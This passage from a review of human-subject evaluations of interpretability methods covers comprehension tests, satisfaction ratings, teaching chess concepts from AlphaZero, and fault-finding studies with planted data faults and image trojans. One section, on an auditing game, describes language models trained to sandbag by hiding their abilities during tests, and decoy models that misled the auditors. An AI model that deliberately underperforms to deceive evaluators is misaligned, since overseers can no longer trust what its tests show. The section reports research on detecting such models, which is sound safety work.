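The interval for the difference in test scores runs from about a third of an item in PatchLens's favor to almost three items in Transformer Explainer's favor. Because it includes zero, the study doesn't establish that either tool taught more, but it doesn't show that they were equally good either.

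For a difference between two group averages, the smallest one that a study can detect with 80 per cent probability is about:

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.8 × 3.1 × √(1/32 + 1/29) ≈ 2.2 items

This matches the 2.20 items that Lincroft and colleagues report. They would have needed about 100 people in each group to detect a true difference of 1.22 items.

They also point out that 1.22 is only 0.80 of the standard error of measurement. This comparison overstates the problem with the test, because the standard error of measurement applies to one person's score, and random errors largely cancel out in a group average. Measurement error adds about 0.4 items of uncertainty to the difference between the groups, while differences in participants' knowledge add about 0.7. A perfectly reliable test would have reduced the smallest detectable difference only from 2.2 to about 1.9 items.

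A test before the session could have helped more, by accounting for what people already knew. Lincroft and colleagues left it out to save time and to avoid drawing attention to the material. Without a pre-test or a group that used no tool, the study can't show how much either tool taught. This is a concern for this subject because, in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that Lincroft and colleagues cite, scores on questions about language models fell in every condition, including the one without a tutorial.

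### What the test could have missed

Lincroft and colleagues treat the inconclusive result partly as evidence of a problem with the test's wording. In one question, three of the four options, including the correct one, mention the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens activities do not. A PatchLens user might have understood the idea without recognising it in those words. They argue more generally that a test shares the vocabulary of the lesson it accompanies, so it can't distinguish people who missed a concept from people who learned it in other terms. PatchLens users still scored above chance on every objective.

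The item about weights accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. Without it, the difference is 0.91 items out of 12. Transformer Explainer users had also started out more interested in learning about AI. The researchers had excluded six people, four of them from the PatchLens group, mostly for breaking the study's rules, and putting these six back reduces the difference to 0.54 items. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis, but the difference was never statistically clear.

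The test also covered only what both tools could teach, how language models produce text. None of the 13 items involved reading a logit lens grid or a patch. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still wrongly conclude from the Colosseum patch that layer 20 stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether newcomers understand interpretability findings. To measure that, the test would need items about what a given patch does and does not show.

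PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, but scored lower. Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages and compared them with accuracy on each objective. On average, the ratings were 4.8 points above accuracy for PatchLens and 10.5 points below it for Transformer Explainer. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The figures also can't show that either group was overconfident, because a rating of 3 doesn't mean that someone expects to get half the questions right.

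People who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer, so self-ratings give some information about overall knowledge. It is unclear whether participants knew which topics they had understood, partly because 15 of the 61 gave all nine objectives the same rating.

The groups differed most clearly in how they used the tools. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many reused the form of a tutorial example. One example, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", shows that the model receives only the text of the prompt, and one participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet. The designs explain some of the difference, because PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with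 a sentence already in place. Despite writing more prompts, the PatchLens group did not score higher on the test.

About a third of PatchLens users reported trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Among Transformer Explainer users, 45 per cent reported difficulty with unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with about 10 per cent of PatchLens users. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that future work could combine the tools so that people learn the parts of a model before they intervene on it.

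### Experience, confidence and scores

Jalali and colleagues tested whether people with experience in machine learning or data science read explanations accurately and know when they have misread one. Most of the 46 participants had not used explanation methods before. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to LIME and 22 to SHAP. The model being explained sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms.

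Participants studied explanations of three homes that the model had classified as low-priced, then answered four questions about each of two new homes. For example, they had to say how the value of one feature affected the probability of a low price. The researchers labelled the features F1 to F5, because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about things like crime instead of reading the charts.

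The average score was 13.73 points with SHAP and 11.42 with LIME (p = 0.12). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 points in favour of LIME to 5.3 in favour of SHAP, so the study was too small to rule out a substantial advantage for SHAP. Jalali and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods were equally comprehensible.

The model's prediction was less certain for the second home than for the first. SHAP users scored 8.18 points on the first home and 5.55 on the second, while LIME users' scores barely changed. Of 20 participants asked which home had been harder, 15 chose the first. One of them explained that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. Yet none of these 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly, which presumably means that none got all four right.

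SHAP users with more years in the field scored higher, but among LIME users the less experienced did better. The experienced and confident LIME users often answered faster, and people who took longer scored higher, so these LIME users may have rushed because the charts looked familiar. Jalali and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, and with about two dozen people per method, either pattern could be due to chance.

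Confidence was an equally inconsistent guide to scores. It matched scores among SHAP users, but among LIME users the median score was 10 for people with high confidence, 14 for those with average confidence and 11 for those with low confidence. The researchers asked for only one overall confidence rating, at the end of the session, so it can't show whether people knew which of their answers were wrong.

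The interviews showed that some participants misread the SHAP charts because each chart had its own scale. A feature with a tiny effect could have a long bar if the other effects in the chart were tiny too, and these participants took the long bar as a sign of strong influence. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales. Researchers could test this change by showing two groups the same scores, one group on fixed scales and the other on variable scales.

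### What satisfaction ratings measure

Satisfaction scales ask people to judge an explanation rather than their own understanding of it. People typically rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree that the explanation is easy to understand, useful or trustworthy. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) used seven such ratings, adapted from a framework by Hoffman and colleagues, to evaluate a question-answering system. The system stores statistics about each component of a network in a structured record, called a Manifestation Unit, and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as which parts of an image classifier respond to dogs.

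Nine people rated the system's answers about a model that generates faces, and nine rated its answers about an image classifier. Experts gave lower ratings than beginners in both cases:

| Average over seven ratings | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |
| Image classifier | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Experts may have noticed faults that beginners missed, or they may just have been stricter. The raters took no comprehension test, so the study can't show which. Each model had nine raters, only about three at each level of expertise, so one unusually strict expert could account for much of the gap.

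The raters also barely agreed on which answers were good. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.02 for the face model and −0.01 for the image classifier. Chouman and colleagues attribute the low values to the difference between experts and beginners, and argue that agreement was high in practice because 78 and 76 per cent of pairs of ratings were within one point.

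Neither argument is convincing. The average gap between beginners and experts was 0.41 points for the face model and 0.65 for the image classifier, but more than a fifth of the pairs differed by two points or more. A constant gap of about half a point can't explain disagreements that large. Pairs of ratings also often fall within one point of each other by chance when most ratings are near 4. If raters ignored the answers and gave a 5 with probability 30 per cent, a 4 with 40 per cent, a 3 with 25 per cent and a 2 with 5 per cent, they would agree exactly 31.5 per cent of the time and be within one point 78 per cent of the time. The actual figures for the face model were 32.1 and 78.4 per cent.

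The ratings therefore show that people were broadly satisfied with the system, but not which of its explanations were better. Readers also can't judge some of the statements they are asked to rate, such as whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a reader can't tell this from the explanation, so a rating of faithfulness is really a rating of plausibility.

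Satisfaction still matters for some purposes, since people may stop using a tool they find confusing even if it would have taught them something. Eight of the SHAP users in Jalali and colleagues' study said the charts confused them very much, yet they scored higher on the last task than on an earlier one with the same test cases. Some of the gain may come from having seen the cases before, but someone who saw only their satisfaction ratings might have concluded that they had learned nothing.

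### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, people rated their understanding of everyday devices, wrote out step by step how the devices work, and then rated themselves again. The second ratings were typically lower, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps in their understanding.

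Explanations of models might produce the same illusion. A reader can follow each arrow in an attribution graph, or watch "Rome" change to "Paris", and feel that they know how the model recalls cities. If so, a self-rating given right after the display would measure how familiar it feels. A rating given after the person has tried to explain the result should be more accurate.

The PatchLens workshop offers indirect evidence. Most of the philosophy students said they understood text generation better afterwards, but some of those who had been most confident beforehand became less confident that they could explain it. One student with a background in computer science reported understanding "a lot less" about how language models work. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a correction of overconfidence, since the same students were making competent observations.

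That is plausible, but people with the highest ratings on one occasion tend to have lower ones on the next even if nothing has changed, because extreme ratings are partly due to chance. The workshop had only 13 participants and no knowledge test, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also showed students unfamiliar results without asking them to write an explanation and rate themselves again.

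In the later comparison with Transformer Explainer, participants rated their understanding after the 13-item test, when they may already have noticed some gaps in it. A more direct experiment could show people the Colosseum patch and have them rate how well they understand it, write down what it shows about layer 20, and rate themselves again. A second group would give both ratings without writing anything, to account for changes not caused by writing. Researchers could also grade the written answers to check whether any lower second ratings were more accurate or just more cautious.

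### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Readers may do well on a comprehension test because they remember the wording of an explanation, but a transfer test requires them to apply what they learned to new cases. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used a transfer test with concepts from AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts represented as directions in AlphaZero's activation space and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

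For each concept, they selected chess positions in which it was prominent and made them into puzzles. The participants were four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of the human range. The experiment had three phases:

1. The grandmasters chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred move and the continuation it had calculated.
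3. They chose a move in new puzzles for the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Every grandmaster improved, the fourth by a single puzzle, and the combined score rose from 25 to 46 per cent. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval for this gain would run from about 3 to 39 percentage points.

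One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the area around Black's king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why the pawn's new position mattered. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the concept's four original puzzles, but found two out of four in the new ones.

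Improvement on new puzzles is stronger evidence of understanding than a correct answer to a puzzle the player has already seen. But Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The new puzzles may have been easier. The researchers could have checked this by giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet, surprising move to the natural one. Testing them on concepts they had not studied would show whether they improved only on the concepts they had studied.

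The number of matching moves is also an imperfect measure of what a player understood. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another, which counted as wrong. One player found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but missed part of the plan behind it, and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept. The researchers could tell from the written comments whether a player knew the reason for a move or had only found the move.

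## Fault-finding tests for practitioners

Data scientists often use interpretability tools to check whether something is wrong with a model. In a fault-finding test, a researcher plants a fault in the training data or the model, gives practitioners a tool, and counts how many find the fault. This comes closer to testing professional skill than asking people to predict outputs or answer questions about a chart, because participants have to judge whether an unusual pattern matters.

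They can fail at several stages. Suppose a bank records missing incomes as zero, and most of the customers with missing incomes repaid their loans. A model trained on these records learns to favour applicants with no income. Catching this with a chart of the model takes four things:

1. The chart has to show the high score at zero.
2. The data scientist has to notice it.
3. The data scientist has to recognise it as an error in the records and not a fact about borrowers.
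4. The data scientist has to act on it, for instance by refusing to deploy the model.

Researchers can count how many participants found the fault, but learning where the others went wrong requires asking participants what they saw and why they answered as they did.

### Six issues in an income model

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work and identified six common issues. They then built these issues into a test based on 1994 US census records, in which a model predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

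Eleven data scientists from a large technology company took part in observed sessions. Each received a notebook containing the data, a trained model and one of two tools, along with a printed tutorial. Six used the GAM charts in InterpretML, and the other five used SHAP charts of a different model, built from boosted decision trees. On average, participants had been in their current role for two years and were moderately familiar with the kind of tool they used.

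After exploring the notebook freely, participants answered ten questions, six of them about the issues. Kaur and colleagues counted an issue as found if the participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing in the answer.

| Issue | What participants faced | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10 per cent of the high earners, the age had been replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
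| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for the same employer: "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
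| Too few examples for debugging | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 issues per person, although the counts in the table total 29, or 2.6 each. Participants were nevertheless confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

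The charts were less useful than the average suggests, because two of the six issues hardly depended on reading one. One was a direct question about whether an old model would still work. The other required participants to doubt that the 20 misclassified people were enough examples to support any improvement. These two issues account for 18 of the 29 successes. On the four faults planted in the data, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 chances (25 per cent), even though a vague expression of doubt counted as a success.

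The sessions had no group without a tool, so they can't show whether the charts helped or hindered. A data scientist could have spotted the three names for the federal government by listing the employer categories. Participants were free to do this, but only one reported the problem, so the charts alone don't explain the low count.

### Noticing a fault and explaining it away

The altered ages produced a spike in the model's predictions at 38. One GAM user noticed that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it "makes sense". This participant got past the second stage in the list above but failed at the third.

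Another participant, using SHAP, checked the chart by comparing averages in the data. The averages agreed with the chart, and the participant gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But this check could not have exposed the fault, because the fault was in the data, and a faithful chart of a model trained on that data would agree with it. Recognising the spike as an error takes knowledge from outside the dataset, such as the fact that people's incomes don't jump at 38 and drop again at 39.

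Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One SHAP user didn't fully understand the values but assumed that the developers of such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Two others distrusted their tool and made little use of it. One complained that it gave a picture with no interpretation. The other couldn't work out how SHAP computed its scores and wanted to go back and check every answer. This participant also noticed that the charts had different scales. Many of the others missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed. Different scales also misled some participants in Jalali and colleagues' study.

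### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues followed the sessions with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw the results of common data checks instead of exploring the data themselves. The researchers registered their main comparisons before analysing the answers, so they could not choose comparisons to suit the results.

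Participants were randomly assigned to see either GAM or SHAP charts, in either a normal or a rearranged version. The rearranged versions switched the feature names in the charts of overall importance and of individual predictions, so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. Each of the four groups had between 46 and 51 people. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

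| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Rearranged compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
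| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only with rearranged charts | Lower |
| Mentioned a suspicion about the data, model or tool | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Willingness to deploy the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Rearranging the names was unlikely to affect reading accuracy, because a typical question asked for the third most important feature according to the explanation, and participants could read the third label whether or not it was correct. These questions tested whether people could read a chart, which is only a small part of finding a fault.

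The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model, so participants paid some attention to what the charts showed. They were more sceptical of the model with GAM charts than with SHAP charts, which Kaur and colleagues count in favour of GAMs. But the lower confidence didn't lead to a clear drop in willingness to deploy. Across the whole survey, 18.3 per cent of participants gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2 per cent were neutral, which leaves about two thirds in favour. The model behind the normal charts was also flawed, because it had learned from the altered ages.

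The survey could have missed small effects on deployment ratings, so it is stronger evidence against a large fall in willingness to deploy than against a small one. By the same approximation as for the PatchLens groups, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between normal and rearranged charts, or about 0.56 between two of the four groups.

The survey also can't show whether the model, the explanation or the display made the GAM charts easier to read, because all three differed in the comparison. The two models were, however, almost equally accurate on test data, at 90.7 and 90.4 per cent.

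Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe the chart axis that showed each feature's score, and sorted the descriptions by accuracy. Few participants knew what the charts measured.

| Description of the score axis | Charts of one prediction | Charts of one feature | Charts of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
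| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Participants who misunderstood the scores often thought they were the model's predictions or the true labels. Someone who believes this can still name the third-longest bar correctly. Participants' confidence in their understanding correlated with their accuracy on the reading questions at 0.49, so they had some idea of how well they could read the charts. The study gives no comparable figure for how well they knew what the scores meant.

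Many participants who favoured deployment relied on intuition or made up reasons for what they saw. One thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited assets. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, though these analyses were not preregistered. Kaur and colleagues describe experience as strongly related to lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations were −0.17 and −0.27, which account for about 3 and 7 per cent of the variation. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while one with four years of experience, looking at rearranged charts, saw no red flags.

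### Would you sell this classifier?

Feature attributions for images might make faults easier to see, since a heatmap can show that a classifier relies on the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted faults by where they enter a model:

- Training data: the background gives away the label, or some of the labels are wrong.
- Model: a programming error resets some of the learned weights.
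- Input: someone uses the model on a kind of picture it never saw in training.

The researchers first checked by computer whether the heatmaps contained evidence of each fault. To create a background fault, they trained a classifier on birds pasted in front of the sky and dogs pasted in front of a bamboo forest. Given backgrounds alone, it chose the expected label 97 per cent of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on them. The heatmaps highlighted the background. Other faults left some heatmaps almost unchanged, so readers could not have found those faults by looking at them. The heatmap of a mislabelled training picture looked much like the heatmap from a model trained with the correct label. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmap after the researchers had reset the upper layers of the network.

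The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason for their rating. Each participant's heatmaps came from one of three methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

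The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained with wrong labels, but participants overwhelmingly gave the model's predictions as the reason for their low ratings. They could see without a heatmap that the model had named the wrong breed. The same was true of the model with reset weights and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds.

The background fault was the real test of the heatmaps, because a model that relies on the background can name every breed correctly as long as the backgrounds fit. The median ratings for this fault were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended the model. A majority said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but many were unsure whether this was a reason to reject the model.

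Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they know something about dogs. With X-rays, a layperson couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one and might pay more attention to the heatmaps, but would be no better at judging them. The study also had no group that saw only the predictions, so it couldn't measure what the heatmaps added.

### Finding a fault without knowing what it is

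In published demonstrations of interpretability tools, the researcher often knows about a fault and shows that the tool reveals it, but a practitioner may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compares these two situations. Its example is an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

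They made models rely on one of three signals: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model faulty if it then moved more than 85 per cent of the pictures to the class associated with the signal, and sound if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

In a computer comparison, heatmaps usually highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it. But they also highlighted the tag somewhat when the model did not rely on it, so a practitioner can't conclude from a bright tag that the model is faulty. Heatmaps were much less useful for the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

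If practitioners don't know about the tag, they may inspect only X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured how similar the heatmaps of faulty and sound models were on such images. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone, but their results are less clear. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. Still, the engineer in the example has no sound model for comparison, and heatmaps from two models can differ for reasons unrelated to a fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, but it evaluates them with a computed score, which doesn't establish that a person would notice anything.

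The 2022 paper also includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned half of the groups that a model might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the predictions:

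- SmoothGrad: a heatmap of the picture.
- TCAV: a chart of how strongly named concepts, such as stripes, influence a class.
- Influence functions: the training pictures that most affected the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
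| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is right if an effective method must lead practitioners to reject a faulty model outright, because only the warned participants who had TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale.

The medians also suggest a weaker benefit. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one, while people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower. People with influence functions gave both models the same rating, so these explanations may have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point gap could reflect a small shift in the underlying answers. But moving from "probably recommend"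 to "unsure" could be useful if the practitioner then runs more tests.

TCAV succeeded with warned participants, but it can only score concepts that somebody has thought to include. It can confirm a suspicion about a hospital tag, but a chart of only medical concepts won't show the tag.

### Trojans in an image network

A heatmap also explains only one picture, so it can't expose a fault that none of the available pictures trigger. Synthetic images avoid this problem because they are generated from the network instead of taken from a dataset. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether such images help people find trojans, hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off.

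They planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by altering a small share of its training data. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face pasted into the picture. Four were triggered by the style of the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were triggered by an ordinary object, so that a fork in the picture, for instance, could lead the network to answer "cicada".

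Nine methods then generated images meant to reveal each trigger. The researchers showed these images to 1,000 people. Each method's images went to a separate group of 100, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

With the best single method, people chose the right trigger 49 per cent of the time. Assuming they guessed at random when they did not recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42 per cent of the triggers (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.49). Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the highest average, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers. Images of individual neurons inside the network were less useful than images of the output for the wrong label, perhaps because the network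 detects a trigger with several neurons, each of which also responds to other things.

The researchers also tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch. Even with this advantage, most methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. This comparison involved no human readers.

Unlike practitioners, participants knew there was something to find and chose from eight options, one of which was always correct. Someone who sees a vaguely fork-shaped image can pick "fork" from a list, but might not think of a fork without it. On the other hand, participants were online workers who couldn't run their own tests. An engineer who suspected a fork could paste one into a few photographs and check the network's outputs.

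A follow-up competition was closer to this situation because the network also had four secret trojans with ordinary objects as triggers, and entrants could use any means to identify them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries named all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two others named three, and the fifth named one. A method from the competition also beat the earlier record of 49 per cent with online workers, although style triggers remained very hard to find.

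Both entries that named all four triggers used a clean network. One listed the concepts that affected the trojaned network more than a clean one trained on the same kind of pictures. A company that has fine-tuned a public model may have the original for comparison, but someone who receives only a finished model does not. The entrants were also specialists using methods they had developed, so the results show what a tool can do when its developers use it.

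### An audit with decoys

Auditors of language models can question a model and examine its activations, so a fault-finding test for them has to cover more than one explanation. In an auditing game, one team trains models with hidden faults and another team investigates them without knowing what the first team did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) bases its game on an earlier one by Marks and colleagues (2025) and adds decoys, harmless models designed to look suspicious.

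The fault was sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two performed below their true ability on some tests, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as double negatives. To win, a blue team of similar size had to identify both sandbagging models, avoid accusing the harmless ones, and present evidence that a referee could follow.

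In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property, here deception, from a model's activations. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, to see whether a little training would reveal hidden ability. Training exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

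The interpretability probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms about the harmless habits. Taylor and colleagues report that the probe results were hard to trust because they were hard to read, calibrate and validate. The team relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts, which the decoys had made misleading. SAEs and some other methods showed promise later, when the team already knew which models were sandbagging.

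One blue team auditing five models is too small a sample to establish how often audits fail. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get no more than one right about 19 per cent of the time. The red team was also trying to deceive the auditors, which makes the task harder than finding an accidental fault. Even so, the team suspected almost every model it examined, a weakness that the decoys exposed and a count of detected faults would have hidden.

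### What a planted fault can measure

Planting a fault is useful because the researcher knows the right answer. With a naturally occurring fault, it may be unclear whether a participant's suspicion is correct. But altering the training data doesn't guarantee that the model learns the fault. The 2022 study's 85 per cent threshold is a good safeguard, because without it participants might be asked to find a fault the model never learned.

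The scoring key also covers only the faults that the researcher planted. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey objected that marital status was the strongest predictor of income, and asked whether a lender should favour married people. That is a sensible objection to using the model, but it matches none of the planted faults.

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones because, as Casper and colleagues (2023) point out, networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. A smiley face that changes the answer 96 per cent of the time is easier to detect than a background that slightly shifts some predictions. Other planted faults may be harder to find because they are so strange. Few engineers would suspect that a jellybean texture makes a network mistake a piggy bank for a ruler. The issues Kaur and colleagues used are more realistic because they came from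 interviews, though with only six people.

The number of faults people detect also depends on how suspicious they are. A tool could raise that number just by making them distrust every model, so the test needs sound models as well as faulty ones. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and practitioners using a tool flag 80 per cent of the faulty models and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, they flag 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the models they flag are faulty.

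Finally, people can find a fault without the explanation. They may spot it in the data, as Kaur and colleagues' participants could have done with the employer categories, or in the predictions, as most of the 54 quality testers did. With a language model, they may find it by asking questions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model that could only query a clinical model detected a reversed effect of age in all three attempts. A study that attributes every success to the explanation will overestimate the explanation's value.

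A design with four conditions deals with both suspicion and other sources of evidence. Some participants have the tool and some don't, and both groups judge faulty and sound models:

benefit = [P(flag | faulty, tool) − P(flag | sound, tool)] − [P(flag | faulty, no tool) − P(flag | sound, no tool)]

If people with the tool flag 70 per cent of faulty models and 40 per cent of sound ones, the difference is 30 points. If people without it flag 50 and 30 per cent, the difference is 20 points, so the benefit of the tool is 10 points. Of the experiments above, only the one with 200 people had all four conditions. Kaur and colleagues had neither a sound model nor a group without charts.

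Some more recent studies with human participants are too small for such a comparison, or measure something else. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts that an image classifier should not rely on. This tests whether people recognise a spurious concept once it has a name, which is the third stage of finding a fault. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners to compare two tools for finding groups of pictures that a classifier often gets wrong. All four preferred the newer tool on every criterion, but the study did not record how many faults they found.

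Few researchers measure how long it takes to find a fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) raises this as a problem for methods that explain one prediction at a time, because finding a fault depends on which predictions people inspect. If a fault affects 2 per cent of cases and a data scientist reads explanations for 20 cases chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one affected case is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. An experimenter can select examples that include the fault, but in ordinary work the data scientist has to decide which cases to inspect and when to stop.

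## Interviews and observation of practitioners at work

Data scientists at work decide whether to open a chart, whom to show it to, and when they have checked enough, whereas in a fault-finding test the experimenter chooses which explanation people see and when. Suppose an analyst at a bank notices that a loan model favours applicants with no recorded income. She might look into it, ask a loan officer whether it makes sense, or move on because the model is accurate on test data. A scored test can record whether she reported the fault, while an interviewer can ask what she did and why, and an observer can watch her do it.

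Interviews can cover years of work, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In an observed session, participants usually think aloud, so researchers hear their reasoning as they work. But the session is short, the researchers choose the task, and people may be more careful than usual when watched.

### Explanations that pass between people

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Seventeen of the practitioners were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the group worked on problems such as credit evaluation, advertisement ranking and lung cancer. The study found that explaining models at work usually involves several people, whereas most of the experiments so far tested one person reading one explanation.

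Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles: builders, who make the model; breakers, who look for its failings; and consumers, who use it. People in these roles discuss the model while planning, building and deploying it. They compare their ideas of how it works with each other's and with the model's behaviour. Participants said that explanations helped build trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model.

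A misunderstanding can therefore start at more than one point. The analyst at the bank might read a SHAP chart correctly and summarise it on a slide as "income matters most", and a manager might then conclude that the model favours high incomes. Testing the analyst would not reveal the manager's mistake. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the researchers only heard about these exchanges. They chose interviews over observation to reach people in more industries.

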